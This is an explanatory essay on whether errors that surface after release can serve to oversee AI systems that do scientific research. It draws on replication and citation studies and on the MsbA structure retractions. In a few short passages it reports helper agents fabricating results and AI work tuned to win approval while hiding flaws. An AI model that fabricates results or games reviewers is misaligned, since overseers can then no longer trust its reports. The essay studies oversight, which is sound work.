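# Delayed error discovery as an oversight signal for AI-generated research

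## What it means to oversee AI research by waiting for errors to surface

Delayed error discovery is a way of overseeing AI systems that do scientific research. The people responsible for such a system release its findings without first settling whether each one is correct. They let other researchers use, test and argue about the findings, and treat the errors that emerge as information about the system's work. Science has always corrected itself partly in this way. The newer idea is to use this process to supervise machines that produce findings faster than people can check them.

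A finding from September 2026 illustrates the problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set 950 AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own) to search a huge database of DNA sequences for new examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, they picked out 3,500 candidates. An agent noticed a repeating pattern next to the gene for one candidate that resembled the microbial system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. But according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's researchers had not worked out what the sequences do, and no peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

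Nobody could tell on the day of the announcement whether the suspicion was right. Other laboratories might later show that the system edits genes, or that it does something else. But if they never looked, Anthropic would learn very little, however long it waited.

### What AI research systems do in late 2026

AI systems now carry out most steps of a research project, at least where the work happens on a computer. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of developments through June 2026, describes one system that writes complete papers for roughly $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. It also finds that the systems remain weak at novel ideas, research-level experiments and scientific judgement. In mathematics, OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open questions in a single day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier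 scientific researchers*.

Some systems also direct physical experiments. In October 2026, Google and Molecule.one connected the Gemini 4 Argon model to a robotic chemistry laboratory and let the system choose its own research direction. Within three days it proposed a way to remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule, and it later planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes. Human chemists adjusted the plan before the robots ran it. Most of the experiments failed to remove the nitrogen. According to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese news report, the chemists traced the failure to two starting materials, used in nearly every experiment, that reacted badly with each other. Neither the humans nor the AI had foreseen this. After the system replaced those materials and changed other conditions, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded.

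It is less clear whether such systems can handle a whole piece of open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models take on. The other was how to build a detector for shifts in the data fed to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

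The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to patch the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for more readable prose. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. A rerun of the data-shift question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the same failures.

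This is a small study. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI is about to improve itself at runaway speed. Still, the rejections were not close. For oversight, the work needed to reach each verdict matters as much as the verdict itself. Each review took days from someone who had already spent months on the exact question, which is why the study covers only two papers.

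### Why judging at release is hard

Research findings are usually judged by peer review, in which a few researchers read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. NeurIPS tested its process in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS does not ask reviewers to verify every line. Developers can also submit many machine-written papers and mention only the accepted ones.

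The difficulty of the judgement depends on the field. Mathematics has the best tools, including Lean, a program that checks whether a proof is valid, but even there a verdict can take a while. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The body that awards the prize for the problem replied that it appeared solved but that the review would take time, according to La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor* (2026). Biomedicine has no such program. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no resources, with a field where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adds a harder category, which he calls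 conceptual research. Neither experiments nor formal proof can be the main way to judge this work, so people have to rely on thinking it through.

AI systems add another difficulty, because their developers train them to produce work that people approve of. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this training leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. There is some evidence that work can win approval and still be flawed. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built that starts from an existing paper and tries to improve on its method. An automated reviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 3.30 for the best earlier system in the comparison. Yet the team also reports problems with citations and the interpretation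 of results, and fabricated descriptions that are difficult to detect.

Expert approval has the same limit. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes how OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research used thousands of agents in October to look for leads in data from millions of brain cells. One lead, which connects the gene DCTN1 with cholesterol, took 32 minutes to find. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that experts preferred the system's reports 75% of the time. That figure reflects how experts judged the reports, and a laboratory still has to test whether the gene and cholesterol are connected in the way proposed.

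### Errors and the ways they come to light

"Error" here covers a slip in code or calculation, a false claim, and an inference that the evidence does not support. The runs by Kirgis and colleagues contained all three. One agent thought that a second experiment had overturned its main result, then found a mistake in its own statistics. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught them each time. The unsupported inference went uncaught when the agent working on data shifts tried a handful of signals without success and concluded that no usable signal existed. The reviewer called this a huge leap.

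Waiting for errors to surface may never expose an unsupported inference, because its conclusion may happen to be true. In that case, a researcher who tested the conclusion would find nothing wrong, even though the original work gave no good reason to believe it.

Later discovery means recognizing an error in a finding after its release. The discovery lag is the time between release and recognition. Errors are discovered through three channels.

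Errors can surface through use, when someone relies on a finding and something doesn't fit. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how Sebastian Pios, a chemist in Hangzhou, was using an AI model to predict boiling points when the predictions kept disagreeing with a standard reference database. He assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original literature, he found errors in the database. Some of the inaccurate values came from measurements about a century old. Errors can surface this way only if the finding has downstream work, meaning research, products or policy that rely on it.

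*Replication* means testing the same claim with new data, whereas reproduction means rerunning the same analysis on the same data to see whether the reported result appears. Reproduction can catch a coding error, but it cannot show that a correctly computed result came from an unlucky sample, because it uses the same sample.

Criticism means examining the work itself, by reading it closely or reproducing it. It can be very quick. On 25 November 2026, a paper by a Stanford physicist, with GPT-6 Astra credited in its acknowledgements, claimed a quantum theory of gravity. One day later, Oppenheim (2026) replied in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that it solved none of the big problems that had stalled earlier attempts of this type. But someone also has to judge the critic's objection. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that Oppenheim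 defends a rival theory, and that physicists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to settle the matter.

Failed reproductions also need careful interpretation. Qazinform describes an attempt by SAI Labs to rerun the main claims of papers chosen for oral presentation at a 2026 machine-learning conference. Of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the lab's AI agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34. Some of the failures will be due to errors in the papers, and others to missing materials or mistakes by the agents.

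### The argument in seven premises

An oversight signal is information about the quality of an AI system's work that its overseers can use to correct it, train it or decide how far to trust it. Bowkis and colleagues say in passing that, in most fields, subsequent research or the behaviour of real systems often reveals mistakes that one experiment missed. This view is hopeful, but turning later discovery into a method of oversight takes more steps than it may seem.

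1. Wrong findings meet a use or a test that is able to show the error.
2. When they do, someone recognises the error and reports it.
3. This happens early enough to matter.
4. People can undo the damage that the error has done in the meantime.
5. If a finding has stood for a while and nobody has reported an error, that silence is evidence that it is correct.
6. Developers can use the late verdicts to train a system to do better work.
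7. A system's past record predicts the quality of its future work.

One can accept some of these premises and deny others. Bowkis and colleagues think that later discovery serves most sciences well but not research on AI safety, where a mistaken assurance could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error. The premises also support each other unevenly. Silence is evidence of correctness only to the extent that errors would have come out, so a low rate of exposure weakens that premise too. Reversible damage makes waiting for errors less harmful but does not make them more visible.

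### A simple model of discovery

A small model helps to keep the early premises apart. Take all the wrong findings that a system releases. Exposure, written e, is the share that ever meets a use or test able to show the error. The detection chance, d, is the probability that someone recognises and reports the error once a finding is exposed. F(t) is the share of eventually discovered errors that people have found by time t after release. The discovery chance q, the probability that a wrong finding has been shown wrong by time t, is then

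q = e × d × F(t)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a system releases 100 wrong findings. Forty of them meet a suitable use or test (e = 0.4), and people will eventually recognise the error in 20 of those (d = 0.5). After two years they have recognised 12 of the 20 (F(t) = 0.6), so q, the share of all the wrong findings recognised so far, is 0.12. The other 88 still look sound. People will later recognise the errors in eight of these, but never in the remaining 80. Waiting longer raises only F(t), which cannot go above 1, so q cannot exceed e × d, which is 0.2 here. If output grows while the number of people testing it does not, e is likely to fall.

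Multiplying the factors is a simplification. The product is exact if d describes the wrong findings that people actually exposed, and F(t) describes the errors they actually found. In practice, the estimates come from different studies and fields, and the factors tend to rise and fall together. If half of the wrong findings are in a busy field, with e at 0.7 and d at 0.8, and half are in a neglected one, with e at 0.1 and d at 0.2, the averages are again 0.4 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives 20 in 100 errors eventually found, but the true figure is 29, nearly all of them from the busy field. The model also leaves out false alarms, in which critics reject a correct finding.

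### Three jobs for the signal

People who propose to learn from later discovery may want any of three things from it, and these make different demands.

The most modest use of delayed error discovery is correcting the literature, which doesn't require knowing how many errors remain. A single discovered error is useful by itself, whoever found it and whichever system made it, as long as the people whose work relied on the finding learn about it.

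To train a system on these verdicts, a developer also has to connect each one to the work it applies to, and needs enough of them while the system is still worth training. Zitnik describes the feedback from biomedical experiments as "sparse, delayed, and noisy", even though those experiments are deliberate tests. Verdicts that depend on someone happening to use a finding will usually be sparser and later.

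Deciding how far to trust a system is a separate problem because it concerns work that nobody has checked. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and this kind of trust depends on evaluating the process. That requires a track record, which includes the number of past findings that succeeded, the number that failed, and the number that could have failed. Overseers can build one by following a cohort, meaning all the findings that one version of a system releases in one period. A list of refuted findings is not enough, because twelve refutations in two years could come from a system with 100 wrong findings, as in the example above, or from one with only 15, nearly all of which surfaced. To tell these apart, overseers need a separate estimate of how many findings are wrong. One way to get it is a random audit, which is a thorough check of randomly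 chosen findings.

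## How much research is ever tested or used

The argument assumes that wrong findings get used or tested in ways that could reveal the error. AI research systems are too new for anyone to have followed their findings over many years, so the best evidence comes from human research, where people have counted how often researchers repeat one another's studies and how often they cite them. Neither count directly measures how often findings get such a use or test, but together they put rough limits on it.

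### How often researchers repeat a study

Few published studies are replications. Mueller-Langer, Fecher and colleagues (2017), in *The Economics of Replication*, examined 126,505 articles published in the top 50 economics journals between 1974 and 2014. They scored each article by how often words such as "replication" and "reassessment" appeared in its title and abstract, then read the 100 most likely candidates from each journal. About 0.1% of the articles were replications, even counting reanalyses of the original data.

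Replication is somewhat more common in psychology. Makel and colleagues (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, searched 100 journals back to 1900 and found that 1.6% of articles used the term "replication". Of the 500 such articles they read, 68% were replications, which gives an overall rate of 1.07%. Replication is rarer in ecology. Kelly (2019), in *Rate and success of study replication in ecology and evolution*, used a computer to search 38,730 open-access papers for any form of the word "replicate". Only nine papers (0.023%) claimed to repeat a particular earlier study.

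Newer samples give mixed results. Agnoli et al. (2021) cite a random sample of psychology studies from 2014 to 2017 in which 5% were replications. But *How Transparent and Reproducible Are Studies That Use Animal Models of Opioid Addiction?* found no replications among 255 articles from 2019 to 2023.

Journals are partly responsible for how little research is replicated. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* (Martin and Clarke, 2017) reviewed the author instructions of 1,151 psychology journals and found only 33 that said they accept replications. This also happens in AI research. The New York Times (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, could not replicate the results of an AI paper, and that a journal rejected her report because it lacked novelty.

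Editors are only part of the reason so few replications are published. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Do Economists Replicate?*, surveyed the editors of leading economics journals, and 79% of the 33 who replied said they publish replications of their own journal's papers. One well-known journal closed its replication section in 1999 because it received too few submissions. Replications bring little credit and can make enemies, so young researchers in particular have reason to avoid them. Published criticism has also become rarer. Comments on earlier papers made up 10 to 20% of what the *American Economic Review* published in the 1980s and 1990s, but only 2 to 3% in recent years.

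### Why the estimates disagree

The measured rate of replication depends heavily on where one looks. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* sampled psychology articles from before 2012, the same literature that Makel and colleagues had searched, but without searching a database first. Nearly 20% of the 1,224 articles described some of their work as replication. Database searches miss over 80% of such articles because a database holds few details about each one. The 20% figure is generous, since an article could qualify by reporting that it had copied an earlier method. Still, it suggests that much retesting happens in papers whose main purpose is something new.

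In economics, estimates range from 0.1% to 60%. Ankel-Peters and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences in what each review counted. The table compares their count with their summaries of three earlier reviews.

| Review | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller-Langer and colleagues | Papers in the top 50 journals that are replications | 0.1% |
| Ankel-Peters and colleagues | Papers in the top journals, 2010–2020, that directly test a particular earlier paper and name it prominently | 0.9% |
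| Sukhtankar | Papers on economic development in ten leading journals that someone has replicated | 3.3%, or 6.2% with working papers |
| Berry and colleagues | Papers in one volume of the *American Economic Review* that someone has replicated, extended or checked for robustness | 60% |

The 60% relies on a very broad definition of replication. One paper in the volume studied how pineapple farmers in Ghana learn from each other about fertilizer. Berry and colleagues coded a later paper about farmers in India and a water-saving technology as a replication of it. The Indian study may well add to what economists know about social learning, but even if it had found none, the Ghanaian result could still have been right, because the farmers, the crop and the technology were all different. Ankel-Peters and colleagues applied a narrower definition to the 52 papers that Berry and colleagues had coded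 as replications, and only one qualified.

Ecologists often repeat a study with a different species. Kelly leaves such studies out of the count, but cites an earlier survey of three behavioural ecology journals in which 25 to 34% of papers were partial or conceptual replications, which change the procedure or test the same hypothesis in another way. The survey found no exact replications. Kelly's own figure of 0.023% is probably too low, because researchers may not use the word "replication" for looser versions. For exposing errors, however, the narrow counts are more relevant, because a different result is easier to explain away when the replication is looser.

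The share of papers that are replications is also easy to confuse with the share that have been replicated. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers, of which 100 are replications and 9,900 are original studies. Replications make up 1% of the papers. If each one repeats a different original study, about 1% of the originals have been tested. If all 100 repeat the same 20 famous studies, only 0.2% have been tested. If each replication paper retests ten different originals, the tested share is about 10%.

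The relevant measure of exposure is the share of original papers that have been tested. Ankel-Peters and colleagues put this share at between 1.4% and 2.6% for direct published tests of the influential economics papers in the reviews by Sukhtankar and by Berry and colleagues. Large joint projects can raise such figures quickly. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports replications of 164 papers at once, though this is still a small number compared with the tens of thousands that these fields publish.

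Many replications also come from the original research team, which may repeat its own mistakes. Inside Higher Ed reported that 221 of 164,589 education research articles were replications, and that the original team carried out 48.2% of those replications. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) found 24 replications in that field, eight of which included at least one original author.

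### Which papers attract a test

Researchers tend to replicate prominent work. Mueller-Langer and colleagues compared 130 replicated economics articles with 1,113 others from the same journal issues. Articles with more citations, and articles by authors at leading universities, were more likely to have a published replication. Older articles and those in higher-ranked journals were less likely to have one. The availability of data or code made no significant difference. The team argues that replicators pick well-known results because journals are more likely to publish the outcome.

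When effort is scarce, it makes sense to test famous papers first, because their errors can mislead more people. IFP, an American think tank, lists four things for a funder to weigh before paying for a replication, including the chance of overturning the finding and the attention it would otherwise receive. But if famous papers come first, other important findings may never be tested, as Hüffmeier and Kühner (2024) point out in *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting*. They want journals to pick findings for replication by set criteria and offer them to outside teams, with a goal of perhaps 20% of a journal's original findings.

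When researchers choose which findings to test by prominence, their results give a distorted picture of an AI system's reliability. Suppose a system releases 1,000 findings. A hundred become well known, and 10% of those are wrong. Of the other 900, 40% are wrong. Researchers test 30 of the well-known findings and 10 of the rest, and each sample has the same error rate as its group. Seven of the 40 tested findings will be wrong, which suggests an error rate of 17.5%. The true rate is 37% (370 of 1,000). The researchers will have tested 4% of all the findings but less than 2% of the wrong ones.

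The distortion can also make tested findings look worse than the rest. Mueller-Langer and colleagues suspect that replicators prefer papers from less demanding journals because they expect to find more errors there. An overseer who doesn't know why people tested some findings and ignored others can't tell whether the observed error rate is too high or too low. In Anthropic's enzyme search, what laboratories learn about the CRISPR-like candidate will reveal little about the other 3,499.

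Even highly cited studies often have no comparably strong follow-up. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) took 89 studies of medical treatments with more than 2,000 citations each. They searched for later studies that were at least as strong as the original and covered the same treatment, condition and outcome. Only 24 of the 89 (27%) had one. Earlier surveys of prominent medical research, which used their own criteria, found that 24% to 58% of studies had gone unchallenged.

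Among the 89, all seven phase 1 trials, which are small early tests of a drug, had a replication, but only 17 of the 81 randomized trials did. A phase 1 trial is a step towards larger trials of the same drug, and those trials test its result again. A large randomized trial is often the last step. The early trials were replicated without anyone setting out to do so, because other researchers had to rely on their results.

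### Citing a finding and depending on it

Use might expose errors in research that nobody tries to replicate. A paper that nobody cites has probably been used little. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found that, excluding self-citations, 34% of papers from 1980 had no citations after ten years, compared with 11% of papers from 2010.

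The share of papers that go uncited varies widely by field. Slashdot's *The Science That's Never Been Cited* quotes figures from the journal *Nature* for papers published in 2006. About a decade later, 4% of those in biomedicine had no citations, compared with 8% in chemistry, 11% in physics and 24% in engineering and technology. In the visual and performing arts, Times Higher Education found that almost 77% of publications were still uncited after five years.

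The share of papers that are never cited also depends on the database. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) found that 29% of 4.9 million computer science publications had never been cited, while figures from other datasets on computer science and language processing ranged from 6% to 52%. The venue makes a large difference as well. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) reports that only 1.5% of papers from computer systems conferences were uncited after five years, compared with an estimated 44.8% for computer science as a whole.

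Most papers in most sciences get cited, but a citation usually doesn't test the finding. Later work can merely mention a finding, build on it by borrowing its question, idea or method, or depend on it, so that the later work would fail or come out differently if the finding were false. Only dependence exposes an error. The study of Indian farmers could build on the pineapple study without depending on it, because the Indian study collected its own data.

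People who classify citations have found that most only mention the cited work. For *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), trained readers sorted 1,969 citations in papers on language processing by function, and more than half only gave background.

Finer citation categories are of limited help in measuring how much research is tested or used. *Reading Between the Citations* (2026) describes schemes with separate labels for citations that use or extend earlier work, but a paper can use a method without relying on the results it first produced. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) sorts citations into supporting, contrasting and mentioning. The "contrasting" category includes disagreement, but also any older method that the new paper improves on, even if the new paper finds nothing wrong with that method.

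Some evidence from psychology suggests that later work depends little on what it cites. von Hippel (2022) tracked citations of 98 articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate by 2015. A failed replication reduced later citations by only 5 to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication, so many authors may not have known about it. But if their own work had depended on the findings that failed to replicate, many of them should have run into problems anyway.

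### How dependence differs between fields

Citation counts don't measure how often later work depends on earlier results, so comparing fields requires looking at how people in them work. Dependence is probably strongest for software libraries, which are collections of code for other programs to use. A program runs a library function each time it calls it, so a wrong answer may make the program crash or produce nonsense, and a popular library has many users who could notice. But a fault may never show up if it is in a rarely used function or if only unusual inputs trigger it.

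If a mathematical proof relies on a false lemma (a smaller result proved along the way), the proof fails, but the failure can go unnoticed. The theorem may be true for some other reason, and a mathematician can cite the lemma without rereading its proof. Mathematicians find the error when they work through the argument or derive a contradiction from it. Checking a proof in Lean catches such errors when the proof is first written, without waiting for later use.

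Chemists often use a published reaction as one step in making a larger molecule. If the reaction's product doesn't form, the work stops. Using reference data tests it less strictly. Sebastian Pios found wrong boiling points that anyone who needed only a rough value could have used without noticing a problem.

Social science seems to be the field where new work depends least on earlier findings being right. Researchers commonly cite an earlier finding to explain why a question is interesting, then collect new data, so their results don't depend on whether that finding was right. A policy can depend more heavily on a finding, but many other things affect how the policy turns out. Unless someone estimates what would have happened without the policy, a false finding can go undetected even after it is applied.

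Some AI-generated research may be used widely soon after release, while some may never be tested. An AI-written function in a popular library could be used thousands of times within days. The proposed link between the gene DCTN1 and cholesterol will be properly tested only if a laboratory decides to run the experiment.

### An estimate of exposure

None of these studies measures e, because they cover papers in general and e concerns only wrong findings. A defensible estimate of e therefore has to be a judgement.

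The share of papers that face a direct test is the best guide to the low end. It is between 1% and 6% for influential economics papers and probably lower for ordinary ones. Published counts miss some tests. Ankel-Peters and colleagues note that students reanalyse influential papers in economics courses, and most of that work is never published. If a student finds a mistake and tells nobody, the mistake still counts as exposed, and the failure to report it is counted in the detection chance, d. Allowing for these checks and a little dependent use gives a low-end e of about 0.05.

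Da Costa and colleagues found a strong replication for 27% of very highly cited medical studies. An ordinary paper is unlikely to face more scrutiny than one with 2,000 citations, so this figure is a useful guide to the high end of e. In psychology, 20% of articles describe some replication of earlier work, which suggests a similar limit, though many of those replications were loose. An e of 0.3 is therefore about as high as the evidence supports for findings with an ordinary readership in the empirical sciences.

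The range of 0.05 to 0.3 is wide, and the true value could lie outside it. Researchers will test wrong findings more often than correct ones if they mostly retest results they already doubt, but less often if errors are concentrated in obscure papers. Some kinds of work also need their own range. Based on the earlier medical surveys, e may be as high as 0.75 for famous findings, and it could plausibly be that high for heavily used software. When AI systems release thousands of findings but the number of readers stays the same, e is likely to be near the bottom of the range or below it.

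The value of 0.4 in the earlier example was therefore high. If e is between 0.05 and 0.3, then between 70 and 95 of every 100 wrong findings would not be used or tested in a way that could reveal the error, however long the overseers waited.

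## When a test or a use reveals an error

A wrong finding may go unnoticed even when it meets a suitable test, so the next quantity to estimate is the detection chance, d. The best evidence about deliberate tests comes from SCORE, a research programme funded by the US Defense Department agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, and tested samples of those claims in several ways. The main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

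### What SCORE found

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. All the claims were positive, meaning that the original paper reported an effect. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance. The median statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect as large as the original paper reported if that effect exists, was 99.6%.

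The most common criterion counts a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By this measure, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. If each paper counts once, however many of its claims the teams tested, the figure is 49.3%. Another 9.7% of papers had a significant result with the opposite pattern when replicated, and 40.4% had no significant result. The effects were also much smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Some shrinkage was likely even if the original researchers did everything properly, because the project picked only positive results, and studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to report a positive result.

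The success rate depends heavily on how success is measured. The project used 13 measures, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The table shows five of these measures.

| Measure | The replication succeeds if | Papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Combined evidence | The original and new results together show an effect | 74.8% |
| Prediction interval | The new effect is within the range that the original result would lead one to expect | 51.2% |
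| Significance and pattern | The new effect is significant and has the same pattern | 49.3% |
| Original's confidence interval | The new effect is within the original study's margin of error | 38.6% |
| Replication's confidence interval | The original effect is within the replication's margin of error | 28.6% |

Most of the spread arises because the measures test different things, and little of it because some apply to slightly fewer papers than others. Suppose that a study of 100 people finds a correlation of 0.30, with a margin of error from 0.11 to 0.47. A replication with 600 people finds a correlation of 0.12, with a margin from 0.04 to 0.20. The replication succeeds on significance, on pattern and on the original's margin of error, which includes 0.12, but it fails on its own margin, which excludes 0.30. The original paper was right if it claimed only that the two variables are correlated,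 but it was badly wrong for a policy that depends on the correlation being as strong as 0.30.

The highest rate in the table is the least independent, because it includes the original result in the evidence for that same result. This would be reasonable if journals published every result, but they tend to publish positive ones.

Outside a project like SCORE, each team usually chooses its own criterion for a successful replication. Cobey, Fehlmann and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, collected 177 replication studies from 2018 and 2019. Of these, 53.7% succeeded by each team's own definition. An overseer who counted published failures would therefore be combining results judged by different criteria.

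Reproduction seems to leave less room for argument, because the data and the analysis stay the same. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) called a result precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, and approximately reproduced if each statistic came within 15% of the original, or within 0.05 for P values, which measure how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. The Center for Open Science reports that 54% of the 143 papers tested reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately.

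These rates varied with what the original authors had shared. When they had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as census records, only 38% did. Authors who share nothing may make more mistakes, but a gap this large probably also reflects wrong guesses by analysts about steps the papers didn't describe. Miske and colleagues also counted a paper as a failure if its shared data or code were incomplete or unusable. Most papers were never tested, since data was available for only 24% of the 600 that the project checked.

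SCORE also tested robustness, which is whether a result survives other reasonable analyses of the same data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow tolerance, and 57% did so with a tolerance four times as wide. Analysts still reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 74% of cases, while 24% found a null or inconclusive result and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. If one competent analyst out of four finds no clear effect, the original claim is less certain than it looked, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

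People forecast the replication results fairly well, but the programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. Passing one kind of test therefore gives an overseer limited assurance about the others.

### Why a failed test does not identify the culprit

When a replication fails, the original finding may be wrong, the replication may be wrong, or both may be right about different conditions. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. A prediction follows from a hypothesis together with many background assumptions about instruments, samples and procedures, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

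Chance alone can make a replication fail, even in a project as careful as SCORE. The power of 99.6% applies to effects as large as the original papers reported, and true effects are often smaller. The median replication had 545 observations, which by the standard formula gives only about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, the median effect in the replications.

Suppose researchers use studies of this size to test 100 claims, of which 50 are false and 50 describe a real correlation of 0.10. About 49 of the false claims would fail to replicate, but so would about 18 of the true ones. More than a quarter of the 67 failures would be false alarms.

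Differences in conditions are harder to settle, because researchers must decide which features of a study matter. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of an American study from 2009 that used President Obama in its materials. A team repeating the study today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Each choice rests on an assumption about why the original effect occurred. If the result differs, the original researchers can reasonably reply that the new study tested a different claim.

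Further work can narrow down the cause. If researchers reproduce both analyses, they may find a coding error in one of them. A larger replication makes chance a less likely explanation, and a study that deliberately varies the disputed condition can show whether it matters. But this work takes more effort than the first test, and few findings are tested even once. An overseer who records every failed test as an error will therefore blame an AI system for some mistakes that its critics made, while waiting until the cause is certain would mean recording very few errors.

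### The protein structures that came out backwards

People can doubt a finding for years without being able to say what is wrong with it, as happened with one of the best-known errors in structural biology. In 2001, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves fatty molecules across the membrane of a bacterium. Related proteins help bacteria and cancer cells resist drugs, so the structure attracted wide interest.

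Crystallographers work out a protein's shape by firing X-rays at a crystal and measuring the pattern of spots that the scattered rays form. The brightness of the spots gives only part of the information they need. To recover the rest, Chang's group added heavy atoms to the crystals and measured small differences in brightness between paired spots. The in-house program that processed these measurements swapped the members of each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference.

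*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) explains why this did not produce obvious nonsense. The positions of the heavy atoms always have two possible solutions, which are mirror images. With correct data, the right solution gives a readable map of the protein and the wrong one gives a meaningless map. With the signs reversed, the wrong solution gives a readable map, but of the protein's mirror image. When Jeffrey deliberately reversed the signs in data from two other proteins, the usual quality statistics were almost the same as for the correct data.

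A detailed map would probably still have revealed the mistake, because the spirals in a protein normally twist in one direction and a mirror image reverses that direction. But Chang's first map was too blurred to show the twist clearly. The group fitted a protein model with normal geometry into the reversed map, so nearly every atom ended up in the wrong place.

The model's high free R factor was a warning sign. Crystallographers use this number to measure how poorly a model fits data held back from the fitting. The group attributed the high value to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once instead of one. The free R factor fell by 7%, to a value not unusual for such blurred data. Jeffrey argues that the extra copies improved the fit because the structure was wrong and they gave the atoms more freedom to move away from it.

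The group later used the same program for other structures, including structures of EmrE, an unrelated transport protein. It published five papers between September 2001 and December 2005. Each new structure seemed to support the earlier ones, but all depended on the same faulty program, and the earlier structures influenced how the group read the later maps.

Gawrylewski reports in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that other researchers had biochemical evidence for a different arrangement from the one in Chang's structures. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, said that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Nobody else had a picture of a complete protein of this type to compare with Chang's. Meanwhile, researchers in the field continued to build on the results, according to The Scientist's *Retracted structures*. The five papers eventually received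 729 citations.

Electron microscopy gave a picture of EmrE that did not match Chang's, but the mismatch had more than one possible explanation. According to *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*, one proposal was that Chang's structures were non-native, meaning that they showed the protein in a shape it does not normally take. This was partly right, as the software and the experimental conditions had both been at fault. After the group corrected the reversed data, one EmrE structure matched the microscope images very well, but another still showed a non-native shape.

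On 14 September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a higher-resolution structure of a related protein, Sav1866, which conflicted with Chang's structure of MsbA. The conflict led Chang's group to trace the problem to its home-made program. On 22 December, *Retraction* (Chang, Roth and colleagues, 2006) withdrew the three papers that had appeared in *Science*. The other two retractions followed in 2007. One of them, *Retraction for Ma and Chang, Structure of the multidrug resistance efflux transporter* (Ma and Chang, 2007), confirms that the program had changed the sign.

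Rerunning Chang's analysis with the same program would have given the same wrong structure. Dawson and Locher could expose the error because their work did not depend on that program. If an AI research system reuses its own code across thousands of analyses, an error in that code could likewise make wrong results agree with each other, on a larger scale.

### Why successful use can hide an error

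Chang's structures eventually met a result that contradicted them. Many wrong findings seem to work perfectly well for the people who use them.

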